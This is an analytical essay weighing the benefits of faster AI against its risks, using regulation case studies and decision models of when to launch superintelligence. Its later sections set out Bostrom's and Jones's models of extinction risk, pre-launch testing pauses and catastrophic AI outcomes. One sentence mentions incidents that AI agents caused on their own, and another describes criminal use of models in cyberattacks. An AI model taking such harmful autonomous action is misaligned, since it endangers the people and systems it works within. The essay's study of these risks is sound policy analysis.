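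During a pause on training more capable models, clinics and schools would still have their current models. They would lose only the added benefit of better ones, which none of these trials measured. Breast screening need not lose anything, unless the pause also limited the supply of AI chips.

### What a year's delay would cost on the roads

Waymo's results can be used to estimate how many serious crashes would result from delaying driverless cars. Its cars have about 0.01 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, a difference of 0.20. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022. If driverless cars eventually took over a tenth of this, or 320 billion miles a year, they would prevent about 64,000 serious crashes a year.

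Suppose a new law delays the whole rollout by one year. If the driverless share would have grown by one percentage point a year for ten years, the delay makes it one point lower in each of those years. That is equivalent to a share ten points lower for one year, so the delay results in 64,000 more serious crashes, spread over a decade.

That figure is probably too high, because Waymo's comparison comes from city streets, while many American miles are on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Phoenix has the lowest human crash rate of Waymo's five areas, at 0.10 per million miles, and the same calculation with Phoenix's rates gives about 29,000. Close to 40,000 people a year have died on American roads recently. If driverless cars prevented deaths as effectively as they prevent serious crashes, the delay would result in about 3,800 more deaths, but Waymo's data can't yet confirm that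 they do.

The calculation also assumes that:

- driverless cars replace human driving and don't add trips;
- they are as safe in snow and on country roads as in Phoenix;
- human drivers don't become safer in the meantime, for example through automatic braking;
- the extra year doesn't make driverless cars any safer.

The last assumption favors the accelerationists, since people usually propose delays to make something safer. But Waymo cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. That makes sense for a technology whose failures kill a few people at a time, because the early release saves more lives than are lost in crashes that a better car would have avoided.

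The number of crashes caused by delaying driverless cars depends mostly on the size of the rollout. In an earlier update, Waymo said it was driving over 4 million miles a week and preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. Banning those cars for a year, with no later effect, would therefore lead to about 46 more serious-injury crashes. A tenth of American driving is roughly 1,500 times as many miles. Accelerationists can fairly use the larger figures against rules that delay driverless cars, provided they also defend the forecast of how many people will use the cars.

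### Harms to set against the benefits

General-purpose models also help criminals. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were combining cheap open models, or illegally resold access to other models, with automated hacking tools that security testers had built to find weaknesses. The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, so organizations with good basic security had less to fear. People chose to commit these crimes, unlike the incidents that AI agents have caused on their own. A pause would leave open models with criminals, just as it would leave existing models in clinics, though it might deny criminals more capable models later.

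AI can also harm the people it is supposed to help. In a large experiment by Bastani and colleagues, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 scored 17 percent worse on exams than those who never used it, according to Machine Herald (2026). One likely reason is that students who get answers from a chatbot skip the practice. In the Sierra Leone trial, by contrast, only 2 percent of Gemini's messages gave students a direct solution. Similar models can help or hurt learning depending on how a school uses them, and measuring the difference required testing them with students.

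These harms and the benefits have no common unit, so we can't subtract one from the other. But counting the cancers found and crashes avoided while leaving out the hacked hospitals and the students who learned less would overstate the case for accelerating AI.

### Why smarter AI may save lives slowly

Insilico took about 18 months to get from choosing rentosertib's target to a candidate drug, which usually takes the industry three to five years. That saved one and a half to three and a half years, but only in the first part of the process. The drug's developers wrote in Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF* that such speed doesn't matter unless the drugs pass clinical trials.

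Those trials take years, and most drugs fail them. US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) figures in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) give the typical length of each phase and the share of drugs that move on:

| Phase | Main question | Length | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | Several months | About 70% |
| 2 | Does it seem to work? | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
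| 3 | Is it better than the alternative, and safe at scale? | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares shows that only 6 or 7 in 100 drugs that enter phase 1 get through all three phases. As of October 2026, the FDA had approved no drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug. The FDA will decide on it in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Its status as an AI drug is disputed because its discoverers combined machine learning with physics-based simulation.

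AI could do more good by raising the odds that a drug succeeds in trials than by speeding up its design. If AI chose targets well enough to double the share of drugs that pass phase 2, the same number of early trials would send twice as many drugs to phase 3. Accelerationists can add that some of the waiting comes from rules that governments could relax, but some of it comes from biology. The MASAI researchers had to wait two years to see which cancers screening had missed, and more intelligence would not have made those tumors appear sooner. Researchers would probably have to wait even longer to test the treatments for aging that Bostrom hopes superintelligence will find.

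Approved tools also help only if people use them. Penda's clinicians saw the AI's advice automatically, but in the cases that experts reviewed, they fully followed only a fifth of its most serious alerts and ignored almost a quarter. The experts judged 92 percent of those alerts safe and appropriate. Google and Fab AI note that voluntary take-up of new tools in education and development often stays around 5 percent. The people with the most to gain may also wait longest, since low-income countries account for less than 1 percent of generative AI use, according to an OECD figure that Live in the Future cites.

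Delay can do harm even when adoption is slow. If a cure arrives a year late and every later step starts a year late, patients lose a year of its benefits, however long the steps take. A delay does less harm when something other than invention is holding people back. A clinic that hasn't yet learned to use GPT-4o well would lose little in the next year if a better model came out a year late, and it could still improve its care with the model it has. A patient whose disease has no treatment can't make up for the delay in the same way.

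## Studies of what regulation has cost and prevented

Regulators can cause delays that leave patients without any treatment, but they can also prevent disasters. In 1957 a German company began selling thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in dozens of countries later gave pregnant women for morning sickness. It deformed about 10,000 babies. In the United States, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug.

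An official who approves a good drug a year early might save more people than Kelsey did, but is unlikely to get a medal for it. Some victims of delay are visible, though. In October 1988, about a thousand AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency soon created quicker routes to approval. These patients knew what they were waiting for, but it is much harder for patients to know what they are missing when the rules have discouraged a company from developing a drug at all.

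### The two errors

Statisticians call approving a bad product a Type I error and rejecting a good one a Type II error. With a fixed amount of evidence, a regulator can make fewer errors of one type only by making more of the other. Gathering more evidence reduces both, but it takes time.

Suppose companies submit 100 products, of which 40 are good and 60 are bad. A strict regulator approves 30 of the good ones and 3 of the bad ones. A looser regulator approves 36 good ones and 12 bad ones, so loosening the threshold lets through 6 more good products and 9 more bad ones. If each good product saves 1,000 lives, the result depends on how much harm a bad one does:

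| Harm from each bad product | Lives saved by 6 more good products | Expected lives lost to 9 more bad products | Net effect of loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 deaths | 6,000 | 1,800 | +4,200 |
| 1,000 deaths | 6,000 | 9,000 | −3,000 |
| 200 deaths, plus a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10 million more | 6,000 | 91,800 | −85,800 |

The looser threshold is better if a bad product kills fewer than 667 people on average. The result also depends on the share of good products. If only 10 of the 100 were good and the regulators' accuracy stayed the same, loosening would cause a net 1,200 deaths, even at 200 deaths per bad product.

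In the last row of the table, a small chance of a huge disaster outweighs everything else. Even the strict regulator does slightly more harm than good, and would do better to approve nothing until someone could detect the dangerous products. The looser regulator, with 12 bad products on the market, would still have almost a 99 percent chance of avoiding the disaster, and if it did, its record would look better than the strict regulator's. The chance of disaster needed to reverse the result is only about 1 in 21,000 per bad product, far too small for an ordinary trial to detect.

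### Drug approvals after 1962

The thalidomide disaster pushed Congress to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962, although existing law had already kept the drug off the American market. That law required companies to show that a drug was safe and gave the FDA at most 180 days to object. The amendments removed the deadline, required proof that a drug worked, and gave the FDA control over tests on people. Control over testing closed a gap that had let the manufacturer give thalidomide to American doctors for experimental use with little oversight. The proof-of-efficacy requirement was meant to stop companies from making exaggerated claims for expensive new drugs. Thalidomide is therefore strong evidence for reviewing safety, but much weaker evidence for requiring proof of efficacy, the rule economists have criticized most.

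*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) was the first serious attempt to measure what the amendments cost. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical drugs a year between 1951 and 1962, but only 16.1 a year between 1963 and 1970. To check whether innovation would have slowed anyway, Peltzman built a model from earlier data on prescriptions, spending on doctors and the number of existing drugs. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the amendments, so he attributed the whole decline to them. The model rested on only 15 years of data, but a comparison with Britain also suggested a large effect. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71.

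Peltzman concluded that people had wasted very little money on useless drugs before the amendments, so blocking useless drugs could have saved them little. He reasoned that doctors and patients would discover within about four years whether a drug worked, and that sales of useless drugs would then fall. Sales of drugs launched before the amendments barely changed over four years. He valued the missing new drugs by what buyers had been willing to pay, and estimated a net loss to consumers of $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on prescriptions.

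Peltzman also found caution outside government. Before the amendments, after one year, new drugs made up 14 percent of sales in their categories outside hospitals but less than 6 percent in hospitals. After four years, the hospital share had roughly caught up. Peltzman suggested that hospital committees might fear publicity from a single bad decision, as regulators do.

Peltzman's estimate of the loss leaves out drug safety, which he covered in a longer study. It also depends on people learning from experience whether a drug works, and doctors are often bad at this because many patients recover without treatment. Reason, a libertarian magazine, predicted in the 1970s that the FDA's defenders would reject consumers' choices as a measure of a drug's worth. Later evidence gave them good reason to. The National Academy of Sciences reviewed drugs launched before 1962, and by 1984 the FDA had judged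 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many were combinations or copies of older drugs, which his main estimate excluded, but doctors had still prescribed useless medicines for years without noticing.

Critics of the FDA call the slowdown the "drug lag". According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, developing a drug cost about $24 million by 1976, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s. *Theory, Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) adds comparisons with other countries and with off-label prescribing, in which doctors use an approved drug for a purpose the FDA has not reviewed. It concludes that the agency kills more people than it saves. Off-label prescribing shows that medicine can work without an efficacy review for every use, but those drugs have already passed a safety review, so the practice is weak evidence for abolishing the FDA. The number of new drugs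 has also recovered. The FDA approved 50 in 2024, though companies now spend far more to develop each one.

It is more useful to ask how strict the FDA should be for each disease. American drug trials conventionally accept a 2.5 percent chance that a useless drug will pass. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the threshold that would do the least total harm to patients. It was 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the usual standard.

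Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the calculation in an earlier working paper of the same name. They rate the average severity of a disease from 0, for no loss of health, to 1, for death. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. They put the harm from a useless drug at 0.07, using data on the side effects of medical treatment. Failing to approve a good drug for pancreatic cancer is therefore about ten times as bad as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer it is slightly less bad than approving a useless one. The calculation assumes that half of the drugs tested work. It also includes harm to patients in the trial and the delay that a larger trial causes.

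By these estimates, the usual threshold is too strict for 20 of the 25 deadly diseases studied. It is too loose for the other five, which include diabetes and chronic lung disease and account for about three-quarters of the cases. For 16 of the 25, the best trial would also enroll more patients than a conventional one. Accelerationists can cite these results against a uniform standard, but not for looser standards everywhere.

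The FDA has since drafted guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. According to *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026), the agency treats this evidence as information available before the study rather than as subjective belief. Using it could let regulators reach the same confidence with smaller trials, though they would still have to decide how to weigh the two errors.

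### Nuclear power

Accelerationists often cite nuclear power as the clearest case of overregulation. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. It compares their overnight costs, meaning what each plant would cost if it could be built instantly, with no interest. American reactors under construction during the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. In South Korea, costs fell over time.

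In the Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, Nordhaus blames regulation for much of the increase in American nuclear plant costs. After Three Mile Island, regulators stopped issuing licenses and wrote hundreds of new requirements, which also applied to plants under construction. Costs had already risen about 25 percent after the 1971 Calvert Cliffs court ruling forced broader environmental reviews. Pielke, in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, reports that the number of federal guides on design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply.

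But costs were rising before most of these rules existed. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs* cites a government report that found an increase of 15 to 20 percent in the year to March 1968, partly because of higher wages, materials prices and interest rates. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, add that 40 percent of reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island. They also criticize Lovering and her co-authors for leaving out interest, a large expense when construction takes a decade. They object, too, to the use of unaudited figures from the nuclear utility in South Korea, the only one of the seven countries where costs clearly fell in the modern era.

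The comparison before and after Three Mile Island also can't isolate the effect of regulation, since high inflation and poor management affected the later plants too. And the new rules did not make every plant slow and expensive. According to the Breakthrough Institute's summary of *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, St. Lucie-2 in Florida, one of the last American reactors from that period, took only six years and cost a competitive $3,100 per kilowatt.

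Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found, in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, that indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and administration caused 72 percent of the increase in the cost of a standard American design between 1976 and 1987. This share includes the cost of bad management, though people sometimes treat it all as the cost of regulation. In one survey, workers were unproductive for three-quarters of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked tools or materials or because other crews were in the way.

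Eash-Gates and colleagues separated the causes of rising costs for the containment building, the steel and concrete shell around a reactor. They attributed about 30 percent of its cost increase from 1976 to 2017 to safety staff and procedures that interfered with construction, about another 30 percent to research and redesign, and most of the rest to declining performance on site. The building's direct costs were only 3 to 4 percent of a plant's total, so these shares don't necessarily apply to a whole plant. The share attributed to safety staff and procedures may also understate the effect of regulation, because the redesign also served safety goals and new rules may have hurt performance by lowering workers' morale.

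Regulation therefore explains a substantial part of the American overrun, especially where the rules changed during construction, but nobody has measured how much. More recent problems also had other causes. Pielke cites a Department of Energy report on Vogtle, a plant in Georgia whose two new reactors cost about $35 billion. The report attributes the overruns there to an unfinished design, late deliveries, faulty components and inexperienced workers.

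Utilities also burned coal in place of the missing reactors, and the smoke killed people. The benefits of the rules are harder to estimate. Nordhaus points out that people living within 50 miles of Three Mile Island received an average radiation dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray, and that long-term studies found no detectable harm to public health. But some rules responded to real dangers, such as a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama that burned through a room full of cables. Even the Cato Institute, which usually opposes regulation, concedes that nobody knows whether the stricter rules were worth their cost.

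### Apps under Europe's privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies use Europeans' personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new releases fell by 47 percent. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so the law discouraged future hits almost as much as failures. Janßen and colleagues estimated that having fewer apps to choose from would eventually reduce the value users get from apps by 32 percent, not counting any gain in privacy.

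Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) objected that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the same time. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the law took effect. Apple's store had no similar drop, although its developers had to obey the same law. Janßen and colleagues had considered Google's policy changes but thought they came too early or too late to explain the drop.

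The objection makes it hard to believe that the GDPR caused a third of apps to disappear. It weakens the claim that the law discouraged new apps less, though Google's stricter reviews could also have discouraged them. In Janßen and colleagues' own survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the law, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. These answers are better evidence that the law had some effect than that the effect was so large.

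ITIF (2025), a pro-technology research group, summarizes a study by Jia and colleagues that found a 13 percent fall in American venture investment in the EU. Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, found that most studies report harm to companies, while some document real improvements in privacy. He warns that researchers struggle to find companies unaffected by the GDPR to use for comparison. France's data regulator, CNIL (2025), doubts that the law's economic effects can be measured precisely. Martin and von Grafenstein (2026), in *Innovation and the GDPR*, found serious flaws in some of the best-known papers but concluded that the law has significantly harmed European innovation.

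### Rules that saved lives or built trust

Car safety rules have some of the best-measured benefits of any regulation. Charles Kahane, a statistician at the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, estimated that safety technologies such as seat belts, airbags and better brakes saved about 613,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, with seat belts accounting for more than half. The agency was evaluating its own work, and the total includes equipment that manufacturers installed before any rule required it. Later research on seat belt laws found little support for Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers who felt safer would drive more dangerously and cancel out the benefit.

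These rules cause little delay because American carmakers certify their own vehicles instead of waiting for the government to approve each model. The regulator can order a recall if a car turns out to be unsafe. Aviation is stricter, since an airliner needs a certificate before it can carry passengers. Car rules show that regulation can save many lives without advance approval of every product, provided that the failures are small enough to correct afterward.

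Rules can also help an industry by reassuring its customers. In the 1880s several European countries banned American pork because they feared it carried parasitic worms. After Congress introduced federal meat inspection in 1890 and 1891, Germany and others lifted their bans, though American threats of trade retaliation also helped. Individual meatpackers could not easily have earned that trust, because foreign buyers had little reason to believe a seller's own tests.

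Peltzman considered whether FDA approval had a similar effect. If doctors trusted new drugs more after 1962, companies should have sold more of each drug at the same price. Instead, new drugs' average share of sales in their categories fell from 10.7 to 6.4 percent, while their relative prices barely changed. So rules don't always create demand, and an accelerationist can reasonably ask for evidence for the claim that regulating AI would help people trust it.

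### The precautionary principle

The main studies of drugs, reactors and apps measure the effects of particular rules, but accelerationists often criticize the precautionary principle instead. Andreessen is wrong that it was invented to stop nuclear power. It grew out of a West German policy that covered the environment in general, with air pollution as a major concern. West Germany's 1959 nuclear law required precautions against damage, but it also aimed to promote nuclear power, and utilities there kept building reactors into the 1980s. American regulators tightened their nuclear rules after the Calvert Cliffs ruling and after accidents, without adopting the principle as a general doctrine. Andreessen could argue more convincingly that nuclear power shows how expensive precaution can become. Nordhaus, for example, criticizes limits on radiation doses too low to have any detectable effect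 on health.

The European Commission's 2000 guidance on the precautionary principle tells officials to weigh the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. In an online discussion of Andreessen's manifesto, one supporter quoted the science writer Matt Ridley, who argues that the European version of the principle counts the dangers of an innovation and ignores its benefits. His criticism applies to officials who ignore the Commission's guidance.

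The same supporter quoted the physicist David Deutsch, who observes that past civilizations failed because they knew too little, so caution about innovation was dangerous for them. People today may also lack knowledge they will need. But those civilizations could not build anything capable of killing everyone, so their history can't show whether caution about such a technology would be a mistake.

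The economist John Quiggin defends a narrower version, in which innovators must show in advance that a product won't cause harm, but only in fields where this makes sense. Most people want such a rule for new medicines but almost nobody wants one for restaurant menus. His example of success is genetic engineering. In 1975, scientists meeting at Asilomar, California, agreed on precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Later research showed fairly convincingly that food from genetically modified crops was as safe as other food. Quiggin would like to slow AI in the same way while people study the risks. The example supports precautions that let research continue, though the public still disagrees about genetically modified crops, and many Europeans reject them.

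### When nobody has measured the worst case

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat could calculate a threshold because they had data on how much harm treatments usually do. A bad drug mainly harms the patients who take it, and a regulator can withdraw it. Many AI products are similar. If a system for reading mammograms misses too many cancers, a hospital can stop using it. For these products, the studies support rules that are proportionate to the likely harm and don't change halfway through development.

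Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence. This is a problem even if its benefits would be much larger than a drug's. Suppose that each good product in the earlier example saved a million lives instead of a thousand. The strict threshold would still be better if each bad product had more than about a 1-in-12,000 chance of killing all eight billion people alive. We can't learn from Peltzman's results or from thalidomide whether the true chance is higher or lower than this.

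A rule that makes developers measure a harm of unknown size may be more valuable than one that sets a particular threshold. The 1962 amendments did this for drugs by requiring controlled trials before approval. The trials delayed good drugs, but they also revealed that some drugs were useless when doctors hadn't realized it. Drug companies can test a medicine on a few hundred volunteers before selling it to millions. AI developers would need a test in which failure does similarly limited harm, and whose results would still hold for a more capable system.

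## Models of when to release AI and how long to wait

We can work out what to do for each possible probability of disaster, even if nobody can measure the actual one. Nick Bostrom did this for superintelligence in early 2026, and economists have built related models that weigh AI's benefits against its dangers. All of these models use assumed numbers for the risk, so they can't settle how long to wait. They are more useful for showing which assumptions favor speed and which favor patience.

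### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but the untreated disease adds a small risk of death every day. He prefers this analogy to that of some critics of AI companies, who compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives. He argues that their comparison wrongly treats doing nothing as safe, since about 170,000 people die every day and everyone now alive will eventually die without a medical revolution.

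Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a well-behaved superintelligence would find treatments that give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

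(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the condition would become (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33 percent.

Bostrom claims only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97 percent, not that a risk that high is acceptable. He notes that the risk figure could also stand for the share of people who die. Because the model counts only average life expectancy, it gives the same score to a launch with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone and a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years. When a reader questioned this, Bostrom answered that the simple model leaves out fairness, and that killing people by lottery may be wrong for reasons that don't apply to letting technology advance.

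The calculation counts only people alive now. This is a simple form of the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist or will exist regardless of the choice. The impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on the choice. Bostrom is best known for the impersonal view, but he leaves it for later work.

### A rule for how long to wait

Launching AI can be delayed until it is safer, just as a patient can postpone surgery until surgeons get better at it. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. The probability that a launch kills everyone shrinks by a fixed percentage each year as safety research advances. The best launch date is the one that gives people now alive the longest life expectancy.

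Suppose the risk has fallen to P, and consider the effect of waiting slightly longer, expressed as a rate per year:

- **Deaths before launch.** A fraction m₀ of people die each year, and each loses a 1 − P chance of living another 1/m₁ years. The cost is m₀(1 − P)/m₁ years of life per person.
- **Safer launch.** Research lowers the risk by kP a year, where k = −ln(1 − yearly safety progress). The gain is kP/m₁ years.
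- **Life in the meantime.** People live through the waiting period, which adds one year per year.

Waiting is worthwhile until the gains no longer exceed the cost, which happens when kP/m₁ + 1 = m₀(1 − P)/m₁. Multiplying by m₁ and solving for P gives the risk at which to launch:

P* = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀)

Bostrom's figures are m₀ = 1/40 and m₁ = 1/1,400. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, k is 0.105 and the launch threshold is 18.6 percent. At that point, waiting another year lowers the average person's chance at a very long life by 2.03 percentage points, while safety research raises it by 1.96 points. The extra year lived before the launch is worth the remaining 0.07 points, because it is one year out of 1,400.

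The wait is ln(P₀/P*)/k, where P₀ is the risk today. With 10 percent progress, the risk takes 8.1 months to fall from 20 percent to the threshold and 9.4 years to fall from 50 percent. The same formula gives the other waits in this table, which match those in the version Bostrom posted on LessWrong, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly safety progress | Launch when risk falls to | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
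|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69.3% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 18.6% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

One of Bostrom's published entries looks like a misprint. He lists a wait of 14.3 years for 1 percent progress and a 95 percent starting risk, but the rule gives 31.4 years. A commenter who rebuilt the model found the same error.

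When safety research is fast, the risk soon becomes small and a short wait is enough. When research is very slow, waiting achieves little, so launching is the better choice in the model even at risks as high as 69 percent. Having no idea how to make superintelligence safe is therefore a reason to launch it in the model, though people would normally take it as a reason not to build it. This is because the alternative in the model is certain death after an average of 40 years, which is worse than a small chance of living 1,400 years.

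The answer also depends on how much longer people would live. If a successful launch raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the threshold with 10 percent progress would fall from 18.6 to 6.4 percent, and the wait from a 20 percent risk would grow from 8 months to almost 11 years. How quickly the treatments arrive after the launch matters much less. Even if clinical trials and manufacturing took 20 years, the threshold would fall only to 18.3 percent, because delaying the launch would still delay the treatments.

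Old and sick people have more reason to hurry. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent, safety progress cuts it by 10 percent a year, and the death rate is constant. Someone with ten years left to live would do best to wait four months, until the risk fell to 48 percent. Someone with 60 years left would do best to wait almost 13 years, until it fell to 13 percent. Bostrom argues that a society that gives priority to its worst-off members should therefore launch sooner than the average suggests. But the young would then face a higher risk than is best for them given their life expectancy.

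### Valuing a very long life

Most people care more about the next ten years than about ten years in the thirtieth century. Bostrom represents this with a 3 percent discount rate, so a year of life counts for about 3 percent less for each year until it arrives. This adds 0.03 to the denominator of the launch rule. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, discounting lowers the launch threshold to 15.1 percent. The wait grows from 8.1 months to 2.6 years for a starting risk of 20 percent, and from 9.4 to 11.3 years for a starting risk of 50 percent.

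The change is greater when safety research is slow. With 1 percent progress and a 50 percent risk, discounting moves the best choice from launching immediately to waiting 29 years. Discounting has this effect because it reduces the value of a longer life. A life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth 35 times as much as one of 40 years without discounting, but less than twice as much with it.

Life after superintelligence might be better as well as longer. If each year were twice as good, the threshold with 10 percent progress and discounting would rise to 24.7 percent, and the wait starting from a 50 percent risk would fall to 6.7 years. Even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately regardless of the risk. The threshold could never exceed 34 percent in this case, because a better future also gives people more reason to care about surviving to see it.

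Bostrom finally allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. Few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Using a typical estimate of this reluctance from health economics, he finds that the best wait is 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 10 percent of its current level each year. Even with all these adjustments, the AI would be launched with a 20.6 percent chance of killing everyone.

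Bostrom also treats being killed by AI as the worst possible outcome. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a small group controlling a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Including such outcomes would favor waiting, if waiting made them less likely. Bostrom points out that he also leaves out the possibility that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would favor releasing AI sooner.

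### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the model so far, superintelligence could be launched today and safety research proceeds at a steady pace. Bostrom's more detailed version separates the time needed to build the system from a deliberate pause between building it and releasing it widely. He expects a "safety windfall" during the pause, because researchers could then study the real system instead of guessing from weaker ones.

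In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years after the system exists, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 or 10 percent a year for the following five years, and 2 percent a year after that. The first two periods, 1.3 years in total, remove almost half of the risk. If the system already existed, with an initial risk of 50 percent and the 5 percent rate for the five-year period, the best pause would last 1.3 years, and the risk at launch would be about 26 percent.

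If the windfall is real, it can also make sense to build the system sooner and then pause before launch, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Suppose a system is five years away, with a 20 percent risk today and 10 percent progress a year until it exists. If someone could speed up development as much as they liked, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to finish it immediately, study it for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed.

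This plan depends on numbers that Bostrom chose for illustration. Nobody has measured how quickly researchers would make a finished superintelligence safer. They might also make less progress if developers had built it in a hurry, without the tools and theories that five more years would have produced. Bostrom assumes the same rapid progress whether or not researchers had time to prepare.

The plan also requires developers to stop once they have a finished system. Bostrom observes that the leading companies are only a few months apart, so a company that paused for 1.3 years would probably lose its lead. Hurrying makes much less sense if the pause never happens. In the same example, launching today would carry a 20 percent risk, while five years of ordinary safety research would reduce that risk to about 12 percent.

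Fixing the length of a pause in advance is also crude, because researchers would learn more about the system as they tested it. Bostrom therefore models tests that a dangerous system fails more often than a safe one. In this model, the best policy is to launch sooner after repeated passes and later after repeated failures. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, it shortens the average pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Testing helps only if developers are willing to act on a failure.

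Better medicine could change the timing more than better tests could. If death rates fell as far without superintelligence as Bostrom hopes they would with it, the pause in the 50 percent case would lengthen from 1.3 to 6.3 years. With a discount rate lowered to 1.5 percent, it would last almost 15 years. A commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such medical progress is, although he models many rates of safety progress. Bostrom agreed that advances against aging, or in preserving bodies for later revival, would justify a longer wait. Narrow medical AI might produce some of those advances.

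### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones models how long society would choose to run AI that makes people richer while it runs but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. Jones estimates that Americans currently value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 0.06 of a year's consumption, which is less than the gain of 0.10.

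As people become richer, they value life more highly compared with extra consumption. They should switch the AI off when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the cost and the gain are then equal. How soon this happens depends on how quickly additional money loses its appeal:

| How the benefit of extra money falls as income doubles | Years to run AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
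|---|---|---|---|
| It halves | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| It falls to a quarter | 4.5 | 57% | 4.4% |

Both assumptions are common in economics, but one leads to a one-in-three chance of extinction and the other to less than one in twenty. If the yearly risk were 2 percent instead of 1, the initial loss would be 0.12 and nobody should run the AI at all. So a general belief that growth is good isn't enough to determine how much danger to accept.

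Jones finds that people should accept far more risk if AI saves lives as well as raising incomes, because a rich person has little use for another car but still wants another healthy year. This makes the accelerationist argument much stronger when it relies on medicine than when it relies on income. Bostrom's high thresholds for acceptable risk depend on the assumption that people would gain centuries of life. Trials of today's AI provide much more evidence that it saves labor than that it extends lives.

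### Learning by waiting or by using AI

Bostrom assumes that the risk falls over time, while Jones assumes that it stays constant. Two other models are about how people would find out whether a technology is dangerous.

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), imagine a technology that might cause a disaster. If it does, some industries that have adopted the technology will be unable to give it up. The longer nothing goes wrong, the more confident people can be that it is safe. Suppose they initially think there is a 50 percent chance that it is dangerous, and a dangerous technology has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster each year. After ten years without a disaster, the probability that it is dangerous will have fallen to 26 percent.

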